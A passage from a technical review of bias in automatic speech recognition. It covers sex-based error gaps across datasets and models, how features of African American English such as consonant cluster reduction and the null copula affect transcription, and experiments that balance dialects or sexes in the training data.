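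*Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions* (Tatman, 2017) compared captions for 40 men and 40 women from California, Georgia, New England, New Zealand and Scotland, who had posted videos of themselves reading words whose pronunciation varies by region, such as "caramel" and "route". The captions had significantly more errors for women, and were not reliably more accurate for women than for men in any of the five places. Tatman suspected that the training data caused the difference. Google does not publish the data used to train YouTube's system, but about 69% of the speech in TIMIT, a widely used American collection, comes from men.

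She also tested whether pitch was the cause. She took a recording of one woman reading the list, raised and lowered its pitch by up to 60 hertz, and uploaded seven versions. Pitch made no significant difference, but the captions had only nine errors in 434 words, so an effect would have been hard to detect.

In a follow-up study, *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy of Bing Speech*, Tatman and Kasten (2017) found no reliable difference in accuracy between men's and women's speech in either YouTube's captions or Microsoft's Bing Speech.

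The link to training data is clearer in French. For *Gender Representation in French Broadcast Corpora and Its Impact on ASR Performance*, Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2019) trained a system on about 100 hours of radio and television. Women made up 33% of the speakers in this training data but only 23% of the speaking time. On 70 hours of other broadcasts, the average WER was 42.9% for women and 34.3% for men.

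That gap came almost entirely from people who spoke only briefly. Among these occasional speakers, the WER was 49.0% for women and 38.6% for men. Among anchors, who spoke often and at length, the median WER was 21% for both sexes. Women were scarce among anchors in the training data too, with 21% of the speaking time, so scarcity alone does not explain why only occasional speakers had a gap. Garnerin and colleagues suggest that the amount of speech per person matters. Their system adapted to each voice, and it could do this better for people who talked for longer. On some programmes, the system recognised women better than men. The same team later tested the effect of scarcity directly by varying the share of women in the training data.

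Other early studies found more errors for men. Adda-Decker and Lamel (2005), in *Do speech recognizers prefer female speakers?*, analysed broadcasts and telephone calls in American English and French, and found error rates 0.7% to 7% lower for women. In the 2020 audit of five commercial systems, men had more errors than women among both Black and white speakers. *Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) tested a Dutch system and found almost no difference on broadcast news (5.5% for women and 5.4% for men) but a clear one on telephone conversations (17.9% and 23.2%). These systems are unlikely to have learned mostly from women, so a shortage of women's speech probably does not always lead to more errors for women.

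### Two multilingual models in 19 languages

The broadest test of newer models is by Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2024), in *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles*. They ran Whisper large-v3 and SeamlessM4T, a multilingual model from Meta, on three public datasets. In Common Voice and Fleurs, people read sentences aloud in 19 languages. VoxPopuli consists of speeches in the European Parliament, in 11 of those languages. The researchers measured the gap as:

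gap = 100 × (women's error rate − men's error rate) ÷ men's error rate

A gap of +10 means that women's error rate is 10% higher than men's, and −10 means 10% lower. For each language, the researchers drew 1,000 random samples with equal numbers of recordings from men and women, and averaged the results. In Japanese and Yoruba, they counted wrong characters instead of wrong words because it is hard to tell where one word ends.

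On average, both models made fewer errors on women's speech in Fleurs and VoxPopuli, and fewer on men's speech in Common Voice. The differences are small in absolute terms. The table gives them in percentage points, and negative numbers mean fewer errors for women. The Fleurs averages cover only nine languages.

| Dataset | Whisper large-v3 | SeamlessM4T |
|---|---|---|
| Fleurs | −1.00 | −0.81 |
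| VoxPopuli | −0.10 | −0.27 |
| Common Voice | +1.06 | +1.05 |

Even the direction of these differences can depend on which recordings are used. When Attanasio and colleagues used all the Common Voice recordings instead of a balanced sample from the validation and test sets, Whisper's average difference went from +1.06 to −0.14. The full set is not a better test, because it includes recordings that Whisper may have been trained on, but a real and general advantage for men should not depend on this choice.

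Gaps in single languages were often much larger, especially on Common Voice, with some favouring men and others favouring women. Slovak, for example, favoured men, while Italian was close to equal. But the datasets contain very few speakers of some languages. Common Voice has only 13 women in Slovak and 11 in Serbian. Fleurs does not identify its speakers, so the researchers used software to group recordings by voice, which found only four men and four women in German. A gap between groups this small may reflect differences between those eight individuals more than a general difference between German men and women.

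The study's significance tests do not solve this problem, because they compare the averages of the 1,000 samples. The uncertainty of those averages shrinks as researchers draw more samples, even though the number of speakers stays the same, so with that many samples almost any difference will look significant.

An average may also not show how many people get a usable transcript. When Whisper transcribed the Arabic recordings in Fleurs, the WER was above 20% for about half of men's recordings and 40% of women's. In Dutch, the two shares were equal.

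### Speakers who are neither male nor female

Common Voice lets contributors choose a gender other than male or female, and the "Other" label may cover non-binary and some transgender people. Attanasio and colleagues compared this group with men in the five languages that had enough recordings. They calculated the gaps with the same formula, using the "Other" group in place of women.

| Language | "Other" speakers | Gap, Whisper | Gap, SeamlessM4T |
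|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | 8 | +4.7% | +52.8% |
| German | 17 | +37.2% | +17.2% |
| English | 33 | 0.0% | +38.7% |
| Spanish | 42 | −2.0% | +11.4% |
| French | 19 | +5.2% | −0.5% |

Most of the gaps are positive, meaning more errors for the "Other" group, and several are larger than the usual gaps between women and men. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and the samples are tiny, from 8 recordings in Catalan to 86 in Spanish. Each random draw used 40% of the smaller group, so each Catalan draw included only about three recordings from that group. The pattern also differs between the two models, as Whisper has its largest gap in German and none in English, where SeamlessM4T has a large one.

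Other datasets offer even less evidence about non-binary speakers. Veliche and colleagues left these speakers out of the Fair-Speech results because they had too few recordings. The available results give some reason for concern, but nobody could estimate the size of a gap from them.

### Pitch, loudness, speaking rate and vocabulary

Physical differences between men's and women's voices are an obvious possible explanation for the gaps in error rates. Women's voices are usually higher, though the difference varies between languages and is smaller in Japanese than in English, for instance. Attanasio and colleagues measured the average pitch, loudness and speaking rate of men and women. These differed in most languages, so the researchers checked whether larger differences went with larger gaps in error rates.

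The 18 correlations showed no consistent pattern, even among the four that were statistically significant. With SeamlessM4T, a difference in speaking rate correlated with a larger gap on Fleurs (0.62) and a smaller one on Common Voice (−0.51). Across individual recordings, the three measures together explained only 3% of the variation in error rates on average, and never more than 20%.

What people said mattered only slightly more, explaining 9% of the variation on average. The researchers measured this by counting parts of speech and names of people and places, and by comparing the number of content words, such as nouns and verbs, with the number of function words. But all of these measures are crude. Average pitch does not measure how clearly someone pronounces consonants, and the researchers did not measure hesitations or background noise.

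### What Whisper's encoder represents about a speaker's sex

Attanasio and colleagues then looked inside the model with probes. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict something from a model's internal numbers, and if it succeeds, the numbers must contain that information. They did this only for Whisper and Common Voice:

1. They ran equal numbers of recordings by men and women through Whisper and saved the encoder's final output at each position in time.
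2. For every position, they trained a separate probe to predict whether the speaker was a man or a woman.
3. They tested the probes and gave each an F1 score, which is 1 if every prediction is right and about 0.5 for guessing between two equal groups.
4. They averaged the scores over the part of the recording where people were normally speaking. This gave one number per language for how easily a probe could tell the sexes apart.
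5. They compared these numbers with the gap in error rates across the 19 languages.

The probes could separate the sexes fairly easily. When the researchers shuffled the labels as a check, the scores fell to chance, so the probes were picking up real information. In languages where the probes separated the sexes more easily, the gap tended to be lower (a correlation of −0.65), which under the formula means more favourable to women.

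A correlation of −0.65 accounts for about 42% of the variation between languages. With only 19 languages, the 95% confidence interval is wide (roughly −0.85 to −0.28), but it excludes zero, so the correlation seems unlikely to be due to chance alone. It does not show that Whisper uses information about sex to transcribe speech, because another factor, such as recording quality, could affect both the probe scores and the error rates. The probe scores were almost uncorrelated with the error rate for men alone (0.13) or women alone (−0.003), so they do not indicate which languages Whisper transcribes accurately.

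Step 4 may also have left several seconds of silence in the averages. The paper says that 1,000 encoder positions cover about ten seconds, but at 20 milliseconds each they cover 20 seconds, and the researchers may have used the same conversion to decide where speech normally ended.

The researchers suggest that removing information about sex from the encoder could reduce the gaps. But if the correlation they found were causal, removing it would shift the gap in men's favour in every language, narrowing it where women now do better and widening it where men do.

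### Dutch sentences and Dutch television

*Everyone deserves their voice to be heard* (Raes, Lensink and Pechenizkiy, 2024) tested five sizes of Whisper on Dutch Common Voice recordings by 133 women and 502 men. The smallest model had a slightly higher word error rate for women (51.4%) than for men (49.8%), while the other four had slightly higher rates for men. The large model's rate was 7.4% for men and 6.7% for women.

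The absolute gap between women and men was 1.1 points with the base model, 0.9 with small and medium, and 0.7 with large. Raes and colleagues nevertheless conclude that larger models are more biased, because the difference was statistically significant only for the medium and large ones. A gap of a given size is easier to detect when error rates are low and vary less from person to person, and it is also a larger share of a small error rate.

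They also tested almost 37 hours of Dutch public television and radio. These are the results for the medium model, which was the most accurate:

| Type of programme | WER, men | WER, women |
|---|---|---|
| News and politics | 19.9% | 15.7% |
| Comedy, children's programmes and informal talk | 31.2% | 36.0% |
| Radio | 33.1% | 20.6% |
| All | 28.2% | 22.3% |

Women did better overall but worse on informal television. With this model, none of the differences was statistically significant, and the radio figures come from only four shows. The large model had a word error rate of 69% on the broadcasts, worse than the tiny model, although it was the best of the five on Common Voice. The researchers suggest that it may have overfitted, but a technical fault seems more likely. The large model was also the only one to pass their fairness test for every type of programme, because it did so badly for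 both sexes that the ratio between their error rates was small.

### Fair-Speech and Common Voice

The largest male disadvantage in recent models appears on Fair-Speech. Veliche and colleagues report that Whisper large-v2 had a WER of 7.91% for men and 3.86% for women. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* later tested models on both Fair-Speech and the English part of Common Voice, with very different results. The table shows six of the nine models.

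| Model | Common Voice, women | Common Voice, men | Fair-Speech, women | Fair-Speech, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 26.9% | 24.5% | 27.5% | 37.9% |
| Whisper small | 18.3% | 17.5% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 8.0% | 8.0% | 3.1% | 6.8% |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 8.6% | 7.7% | 4.6% | 9.1% |
| Granite 8B | 11.0% | 10.7% | 6.4% | 10.1% |

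On Common Voice, all nine models had equal or slightly higher error rates for women than for men. On Fair-Speech, all nine had higher error rates for men, by a factor of 1.3 to 2.4. Since the models are the same, the difference between the datasets must come from the speakers or their recordings.

Race is a more likely explanation for the difference between men and women on Fair-Speech than the one the researchers give. Men made most of the recordings by Black speakers, the group with the highest error rates, while women made most of those by Asian speakers. The researchers point out the influence of race in their results by first language, but not in their results by sex. They suggest instead that everyone on Fair-Speech read the same sentences, which would reveal differences between voices that the varied sentences of Common Voice hide, but the Fair-Speech speakers worded their own commands.

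By a rough calculation, race could account for a large part of the gap that Meta measured between men and women, but not all of it. With Whisper large-v2, Black speakers had a WER of 9.52%, and everyone else averaged about 4.0%. If sex made no difference within either group, and men made three-quarters of the Black speakers' recordings, men would have a WER of about 6.7% and women 4.7%. That difference is about half of Meta's 4.1-point gap. Even if men had made all of the Black speakers' recordings, the gap would be only 3.6 points.

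The rest could come from a larger sex gap among Black speakers, as in the 2020 audit, or from a few men whose transcripts were very poor. The second possibility would fit *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, where the sex gap disappeared in a comparison that matched speakers and removed those with extreme error rates. Veliche and colleagues ran a regression that allows for such individuals, and men still had 1.39 times the error rate of women, but the regression did not adjust for race. Fair-Speech is public, so other researchers could run one that also adjusts for race.

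### Results from other datasets and systems

Recent papers still repeat the older expectation that women are misheard more often. *Acoustic-based Gender Differentiation in Speech-aware Language Models* (2025), for example, cites two studies as showing that Whisper is more accurate for men. Results from other datasets are mixed. *Speech Robust Bench* (2024) tested models on distorted audio and found that the models did worse on average for women in English and Spanish audiobooks, and worse for men in TED talks, meetings and Common Voice.

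Differences between men and women on LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook recordings, may come from individual readers rather than from sex. Liu and colleagues found that men had significantly fewer errors than women on its easier test set and significantly more on its harder one, but neither gap was significant once they allowed for differences between readers. *AHELM* (2025) reports that several of Google's Gemini models made fewer errors for men on LibriSpeech, most clearly Gemini 2.5 Flash, while OpenAI's Whisper service and GPT-4o showed no significant difference. Its statistical test treats 2,000 recordings as independent, although each reader supplied many of them, so the Gemini result may also depend on a few readers. On Fleurs, most of the models showed no significant difference.

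*Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Saha, Bao and Patwari, 2026) tested two systems that write phonetic symbols instead of words. Error rates were similar for men and women in three collections of English speech, including CORAAL, and the small differences did not consistently favor either sex. In a fourth collection, WAXAL, one system's error rate was 6.7 points higher for women, while the other's was 14.9 points lower for women. The second difference was not significant because the data included only 52 samples from men.

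### Whether women's speech is more standard

Veliche and colleagues explain the gap on Fair-Speech with the long-standing sociolinguistic finding that women tend to use more standard forms than men. Women's speech would then be closer to the training transcripts, even if men recorded most of the audio. Garnerin and colleagues note that Adda-Decker and Lamel offered a similar explanation and also a simpler one, that more of the men in their broadcasts were not professional speakers and had prepared less.

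If the explanation is right, the gap should be larger in conversation than in reading, because people reading aloud don't choose their words or grammar. Some of the evidence fits. Men were misheard more often in the American interviews and the Dutch telephone calls, while there was little difference in read English sentences from Common Voice or in Dutch news broadcasts. But Attanasio and colleagues found smaller gaps in parliamentary speeches than in read sentences. Those speeches are a weak test, because they are formal and many speakers prepare them. On Dutch television, however, women were misheard more often in informal programmes, where men should have been at the greatest disadvantage.

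The phonetic study's reference transcripts came from software that converts written words into phonetic symbols, regardless of how the speaker pronounced them. Speakers with standard pronunciation should therefore score better, but women had no clear advantage on CORAAL. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, which used ordinary speech recognition systems on CORAAL, found higher word error rates for men in every analysis, though only some of the differences were significant. If both results are right, the men's extra errors may come more from grammar, word choice or hesitation than from pronunciation.

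The explanation also cannot account for languages and datasets in which men do better. Harris and colleagues found that women usually did better among speakers of minority dialects of American English, but men did better among speakers of Mainstream US English. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to compare men and women who use similar numbers of non-standard forms and hesitations. If the sex gap disappeared, these differences in speech would explain it.

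## Which features of African American English cause errors

An average error rate can show that a system does worse on AAE, but not which parts of the dialect cause the errors. Some linguists therefore measure the effect of one feature of pronunciation or grammar at a time. Their results can help developers decide what speech to collect. They can also help show whether models fail mainly because they misrecognize AAE sounds or because they favor the wording of Mainstream US English.

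### Two features and their rules

Consonant cluster reduction is one of the two features that researchers have studied most closely. A speaker drops the last consonant of a group at the end of a word, so "test" becomes "tes" and "cold" becomes "col". Speakers do this systematically, dropping the consonant more often before another consonant, as in "first place", than before a vowel, as in "first area". They also drop it more often when it belongs to the word itself, as in "wind", than when it marks the past tense, as in "guessed". Speakers of other varieties, including Standard English, also reduce clusters, but at different rates.

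The second feature is the null copula, the absence of "is" or "are" in sentences such as "she happy" or "they walking too fast". AAE speakers can leave out "is" and "are", but not "was" or "were", and only where a speaker of Mainstream US English could contract the verb. They can say "she happy" because "she's happy" is possible, but they keep the "is" at the end of "I know where she is" because it can't be contracted there.

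Researchers can measure the effect of a reduced word by checking whether the system transcribed it correctly. When a speaker leaves out "is", there is no word to check, so researchers can measure the effect only through the error rate of the surrounding speech.

### Four experiments on CORAAL

The most detailed study of these features is *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026), by Hamid Mojarad and Kevin Tang. They selected 10,036 utterances (stretches of speech between two pauses) by 223 speakers from all eight parts of CORAAL, with recordings from 1966 to 2019.

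The researchers ran five public systems without adapting them. Two use Kaldi, an older design with separate acoustic and language models, one trained on 250 hours of speech and the other on 2,500. Two are the base and large versions of wav2vec 2.0, fine-tuned on 960 hours of audiobooks and run without a language model. The fifth is Whisper tiny.en, the smallest English-only Whisper model.

CORAAL's transcribers left out copulas when speakers did, so the researchers could find these omissions in the text with a classifier and check its output by hand. The transcribers spelled reduced words in the standard way, so the researchers found those with forced alignment, in which software matches the transcript to the audio and chooses whichever listed pronunciation, such as "test" or "tes", fits better.

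They wanted to know whether the two features together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. This seemed possible because an error on one word can spread to its neighbours. In earlier work that the researchers cite, a system could turn "be comin'" into "became". They ran four experiments:

1. In 4,891 utterances with clusters but no place for a copula, they compared reduced and full clusters.
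2. In 2,706 utterances with a place for a copula but no clusters, they compared missing and spoken copulas.
3. In 2,439 utterances with both, they tested how the features combined to affect the utterance's WER.
4. In the same utterances, they tested how the features combined to affect the word with the cluster.

The table gives the overall error rates and the results of the first two experiments. The odds ratio is a system's odds of getting a word exactly right when the speaker pronounced the full cluster, divided by its odds when the speaker reduced it. If a system gets 60% of words with reduced clusters right, a ratio of 2 means it would get 75% of words with full clusters right.

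| System | Overall WER | Odds ratio for the word | Added WER, reduced cluster | Added WER, missing copula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, 250 hours | 56.4% | 2.14 | 0.8 points | 9.7 points |
| Kaldi, 2,500 hours | 55.3% | 2.16 | 0.3 points | 13.6 points |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 47.9% | 1.93 | 1.7 points | 11.1 points |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 42.1% | 1.56 | 2.9 points | 13.0 points |
| Whisper tiny.en | 28.5% | 1.23 | 0.5 points | 11.7 points |

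All five systems were less likely to transcribe a word correctly when its consonant cluster was reduced, but only wav2vec 2.0 large had a statistically significant rise in WER across the utterance. A missing copula raised the utterance's WER by roughly 10 to 14 points in every system.

When both features could occur, a missing copula still raised WER, by 3.0 points for wav2vec 2.0 base and up to 9.0 for Whisper. Reduced clusters had no significant effect. The two effects added up without compounding in any system, but the confidence intervals allow a combined effect up to eight points smaller than the sum or four points larger. The experiment also had little chance of detecting compounding, because cluster reduction barely changes an utterance's error rate.

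The fourth experiment is a better test. In every system except Whisper, the odds of a correct transcription were 1.5 to 1.8 times as high for a word when the speaker pronounced its consonant cluster in full. In all five systems, the odds were 1.3 to 1.6 times as high when the speaker pronounced a copula elsewhere in the utterance. Neither effect made the other significantly stronger. When the researchers split the data by type of copula, they found one significant interaction in 30 tests, about what chance would produce.

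### What a missing "is" might be measuring

The copula effect is large, but its cause is unclear because the researchers did not examine what the systems wrote where the verb was missing. One extra word in an eight-word utterance adds 12.5 points to the WER, so consistently turning "she happy" into "she is happy" could by itself produce an effect of about the size they found.

The fourth experiment suggests that leaving out "is" also causes errors in other words in the utterance. But people who leave out "is" probably use other AAE features in the same utterance, which the researchers did not mark and which could also cause errors. Recording quality is another possible cause. In the third and fourth experiments, most utterances with a spoken copula came from Washington interviews recorded between 2015 and 2017, while those without one came from more of the collection, including interviews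 from the 1960s. The statistical models did not adjust for this difference, and the researchers acknowledge that it may explain part of the effect.

The figures for cluster reduction, by contrast, may be too low. Two people listened to 2,714 of the words and agreed on whether the speaker had reduced the cluster in only 60% of them. The alignment software agreed with one listener on 64% of the words and with the other on 41%. If many labels are wrong, each group contains words that belong in the other, which would hide some of the real difference between words with and without reduced clusters.

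Scoring also affects the two features differently. After a first look at the output, the researchers report that wav2vec 2.0 often wrote "tes" for "test" or "dat" for "that", as the speaker had said it. CORAAL uses standard spelling, so each of these counts as an error. For the copula, writing exactly what the speaker said counts as correct.

### Larger versions of the same systems

Overall WER was 5.8 points lower in wav2vec 2.0 large than in base, and 1.1 points lower when Kaldi had ten times as much training speech. But a missing copula had a larger effect in the better version of each system. For cluster reduction, the odds ratio fell from 1.93 to 1.56 in wav2vec 2.0, while the effect on the utterance's WER rose. In Kaldi the odds ratio hardly changed.

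Neither effect consistently shrank as overall accuracy improved. The results don't show that scale makes either effect worse, though, because the researchers did not test whether the differences between versions were statistically significant, and the confidence intervals for the copula effects overlap.

They show even less about the Whisper models that most people use. Large-v2 has about 40 times as many parameters as the tiny model and made about half as many errors in OpenAI's own test on CORAAL. A much larger decoder might more often recover "test" from "tes", but it might also more often insert an "is" that the speaker did not say. The study included no large Whisper model and no system with a pretrained text model as its decoder.

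### Word lists from the Pacific Northwest

*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) studied pronunciation alone by testing four commercial services on people reading different words in the same sentence, "write ___ today". The 16 speakers, two men and two women from each of four ethnic groups, were all long-term residents of the Pacific Northwest who grew up speaking English. The error rates are from 2022, and the services have changed since then.

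| Speakers | WER, Amazon | WER, Apple | WER, Google | WER, IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7% | 14% | 16% | 21% |
| African American | 9% | 24% | 26% | 21% |
| Yakama | 12% | 24% | 23% | 23% |
| Chicano | 13% | 24% | 21% | 35% |

Everyone read the same kind of material and came from the same region, so differences in grammar or geography can't easily explain the gaps. But each group had only four people, so one unusual speaker could account for several points of a gap.

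Scott and colleagues also devised a phonetic error rate. They took a linguist's record of the sounds each person made and compared it with the dictionary pronunciation of the words the service wrote:

phonetic error rate = (substituted + deleted + inserted sounds) ÷ sounds the speaker made

If a service writes "into da" for "in today", it gets both words wrong but most of the sounds right. The phonetic error rate was 42% to 54% lower than the WER, depending on the service. The researchers say this confirms that the bias comes mainly from acoustic modelling. It doesn't, because a wrong word usually shares some sounds with the right one whatever caused the mistake, so any measure that gives partial credit will be lower. The reduction is also an average over all speakers, so it cannot explain a difference between groups.

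One study of four speech recognition services attributes the higher error rates of African American speakers mainly to two vowel features: pronouncing "cot" and "caught" differently, which many people in the region no longer do, and pronouncing "pin" and "pen" alike. The study's counts are too small to support this. Only 13 of Apple's 1,854 errors on African American speakers coincided with either vowel feature or with consonant cluster reduction (such as "tes" for "test"), and the share was even smaller for the other three services. White speakers also kept "cot" and "caught" apart almost as often as African American speakers (4.0 times per speaker, compared with 4.3) and reduced clusters slightly more often (8.75 times, compared with 8).

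The error rates are better evidence than this analysis. They show that a gap can appear even in speech with no AAE grammar.

### Traces of the missing consonant in Whisper's encoder

*Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) examines how speech models represent reduced words internally. Using 6,760 words from the Washington and Detroit parts of CORAAL, Mojarad and Tang trained probes on the output of each of the 12 layers in the encoder of Whisper small and the base version of wav2vec 2.0.

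The first probe typically told reduced clusters from full ones 70% to 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers trained the second on the "n" in words ending in "nt" or "nd" whose final consonant the speaker had dropped, then tested whether it could tell the two endings apart in fully pronounced words. At the best layers, it was right about 95% of the time with both models. When the researchers shuffled the labels as a check, accuracy fell to roughly chance.

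Mojarad and Tang conclude that the models keep traces of the consonant rather than treating it as simply absent. Another explanation is that the probe recognised whole words. Each layer combines information from the entire utterance, so the representation of an "n" may also reflect whether the word is "and" or "want". The researchers used different speakers for training and testing and limited how often each word appeared, but they do not describe any step to prevent the same words from appearing in both sets.

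Under either explanation, the encoder holds information that could help the decoder write the right word. This weakens the idea that Whisper's encoder cannot handle this feature. It does not show that the decoder causes the errors, because the study did not check which of these words Whisper transcribed correctly. The labels also came from forced alignment, so some of the first probe's apparent mistakes may be labeling errors.

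### Adding a language model to the same encoder

Adding a language model while keeping the encoder fixed is a more direct way to test how language modelling affects errors. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2025) used this method with wav2vec 2.0 large and a simple language model that predicts each word from the four before it. The test data were 34 hours of Washington interviews from 1968 and 1969. The paper examined words prone to cluster reduction and words ending in "-ing", which many English speakers pronounce "-in".

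The researchers expected context to help most with similar-sounding words. Cluster reduction shortens words, and short words tend to have more neighbours, meaning words that differ by a single sound. "Tes", the reduced form of "test", has 21, including "guess" and "ten". With the language model, errors on the words studied fell from 12,734 to 8,283, and the share of those errors in which the system wrote a neighbour fell from 7.9% to 3.3%. Confusion between neighbours therefore accounted for few of the errors even without a language model.

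WER was higher for utterances with a reduced consonant cluster than for those with the full form, by 2.6 points without the language model and 3.1 points with it. The gap remained because context helped with full and reduced words alike.

The overall improvement is probably overstated. Mojarad and Tang trained the language model on transcripts of Washington interviews, including those in the test, so its training data contained the sentences it was helping to predict. The model also learned AAE grammar from the transcripts, which an ordinary language model would have had little chance to do.

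### Sound or wording

The evidence that pronunciation causes errors comes mainly from the word lists and the identical phrases of the 2020 audit, which hold the wording constant and still show gaps in error rates. But such tests cannot detect errors caused by grammar, and the copula experiments suggest that a single grammatical feature can make the transcription of an utterance worse than a dropped consonant does.

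However, a grammatical feature need not cause errors through a language model. The copula effect was about as large in wav2vec 2.0, which ran without a language model, as in Whisper. If the effect came only from a decoder biased toward "is", it should have been much smaller in wav2vec 2.0. Recording quality or other AAE features in the same utterances could explain this, or the encoder may have learned common word sequences during training. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* cites a 2024 study in which wav2vec 2.0 relied more on predictable wording than a system with an explicit language model did. Newer models may therefore not have separate parts for sound and language that a developer could fix one at a time.

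The same paper cites evidence that larger models also depend heavily on word order. Whisper large-v3 and two other models did better than human listeners on coherent sentences, but only about as well as them when the words were scrambled. This reliance could help a model recover "test" from "tes" but hurt it on "she happy". Whisper tiny.en fits that pattern. It had the weakest cluster effect of the five systems and the largest copula effect in the third experiment, but it is only one small model.

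Systems built on text models could have more trouble with AAE grammar because their training text contains so little of it. According to figures cited in the same paper, AAE makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in open collections of training text, and common quality filters remove it more often than mainstream English. Systems can also learn to standardise grammar from the transcripts they are trained on. Heuser and colleagues suspect that both Rev's transcribers and the speech recognition system trained on their work tend to turn AAE grammar into standard grammar.

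Research on Newcastle English, a dialect of north-east England, shows how pronunciation can account for most errors even if grammar does more harm each time it occurs. *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English* (Serditova and Tang, 2026) classified 3,005 errors linked to the dialect in Rev AI's transcripts of 83 speakers. Pronunciation accounted for 60.8%, as when "like" became "lake", local vocabulary for 19.6% and grammar for 7.8%. In another 9.8%, the system replaced a dialect form with a standard one. An earlier study, *Automatic Speech Recognition Biases in Newcastle English* (Serditova, Tang and Steffens, 2025), gives examples of such replacements, including "four months" for "four month" and "our" for the local "wor".

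Pronunciation affects nearly every word a person says, while a given grammatical feature may come up once in several sentences. In the 2020 audit's coded snippets, AAE pronunciation features were seven times as common as grammatical ones. Mojarad and Tang recommend prioritizing the null copula when collecting training speech, but whether that would prevent the most errors depends on how often people use it. Their experiments don't show how often that is, because they selected only utterances in which at least one of the two features could occur.

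## Whether more varied training speech closes the gaps

Researchers who find a gap between groups of speakers often recommend training on more diverse speech. This can mean collecting more hours from everywhere, as OpenAI did for Whisper, balancing the data so that each group supplies an equal share, or adding recordings of one group that current models transcribe badly. Doubling a dataset in which 2% of the speech is African American English (AAE) doubles the hours of AAE but leaves its share at 2%, whereas discarding recordings of the majority raises that share without adding any AAE.

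### More hours from everywhere

The most encouraging result comes from Meta, which compared a model trained on 29,800 hours of speech with one trained on over 2 million. Errors fell proportionally more for Black speakers, but the second model was also larger. Chen and colleagues varied only the hours, adding more of the same mix of recordings. Recognition improved for most languages but worsened for some, including Cantonese. They suspect that other Chinese speech interfered, but did not test this.

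Their largest model, with 18 billion parameters, gained little from more data. Doubling its training set to 360,000 hours lowered the error rate from 15.2% to 15.0% in Korean and from 7.5% to 7.2% in Japanese, and made no difference in English or Mandarin. Results for whole languages are only a rough guide to dialects, but if adding Mandarin training data can worsen recognition of Cantonese, adding Mainstream US English might also worsen recognition of a less common dialect.

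### Equal shares of women and men

ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, directly tested the effect of balancing women's and men's speech in the training data. They fine-tuned Whisper small 11 times on audiobook chapters from LibriSpeech, raising the share read by women from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Every training set had 2,671 chapters, so the amount of data hardly changed. The test set had 17 women and 16 men. The table shows seven of the 11 mixes.

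| Share of women in training | WER, women | WER, men | Gap (men minus women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 11.69% | 9.07% | −2.62 points |
| 0% | 8.48% | 8.42% | −0.06 points |
| 10% | 8.15% | 9.62% | +1.47 points |
| 40% | 9.11% | 8.33% | −0.78 points |
| 50% | 8.50% | 8.94% | +0.44 points |
| 70% | 7.49% | 7.68% | +0.19 points |
| 80% | 9.59% | 10.23% | +0.64 points |
| 100% | 7.62% | 9.51% | +1.89 points |

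The gap between men's and women's error rates was smallest when the training data included no women. Men's error rate was slightly higher than women's when the data had equal shares of each, and 1.89 points higher when it had only women.

Fine-tuning Whisper only on men reading LibriSpeech audiobooks cut its errors on women's speech by 27%. One reason may be that Whisper had already learned from web audio that must have included many women and men. Fine-tuning probably taught it mostly how audiobooks sound and how LibriSpeech transcripts are written, which it could learn from readers of either sex.

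The sex of the training speakers matters more when a model has no such background. In *Gender domain adaptation for automatic speech recognition task* (2020), a model trained only on men's LibriSpeech recordings had a WER of 9.8% for women, compared with 7.9% for one trained only on women's. Training on both, with almost twice as much data, lowered the WER for women to 4.6%. Fine-tuning this model on women's recordings barely improved its accuracy for women and reduced it for men.

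The results could also reflect chance. Across all 11 mixes, the correlation between the share of women and the gap is only 0.36, which is not statistically significant. The overall WER jumped from 7.58% with 70% women to 9.91% with 80%, although the two mixes are similar. ElGhazaly and colleagues report only one model per mix, so the choice of chapters or randomness in training could have caused such jumps. The set with 80% women also gave worse results for both sexes than the set with only women, which does not fit their suggestion that mixed sets do better because they cover a wider range of pitch. Their conclusion that 60% to 70% women is the best compromise is too precise for this evidence.

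Even the original gap is uncertain. *Fairness in Automatic Speech Recognition Isn’t a One-Size-Fits-All* (2025), a later paper by the same team, reports a WER of 7.31% for women and 7.91% for men with the same model and test set. Women now have the lower error rate, and both rates are lower than almost all those of the fine-tuned models in the first paper. The results may differ because the two papers normalised the transcripts differently.

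### Equal hours of three Irish dialects

Irish has three main dialects and no spoken standard, so developers have no obvious majority variety to favour. In *Towards dialect-inclusive recognition in a low-resource language* (2023), Lonergan, Qian and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual version of wav2vec 2.0 on equal amounts of speech from each dialect, then removed or added one dialect at a time. Every training set also included about five hours of non-native speech. The table gives the WER for speakers of each dialect.

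| Training speech | Ulster | Connacht | Munster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 hours of each dialect | 39.7% | 34.2% | 34.1% |
| 16 hours each of Ulster and Connacht, no Munster | 40.5% | 38.1% | 46.2% |
| 16 hours of each dialect | 37.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| 16 hours of each, plus 30 of Ulster | 31.0% | 28.6% | 25.8% |
| 16 hours of each, plus 30 of Munster | 34.5% | 28.2% | 23.6% |
| 46 hours of each dialect | 26.3% | 23.7% | 20.0% |

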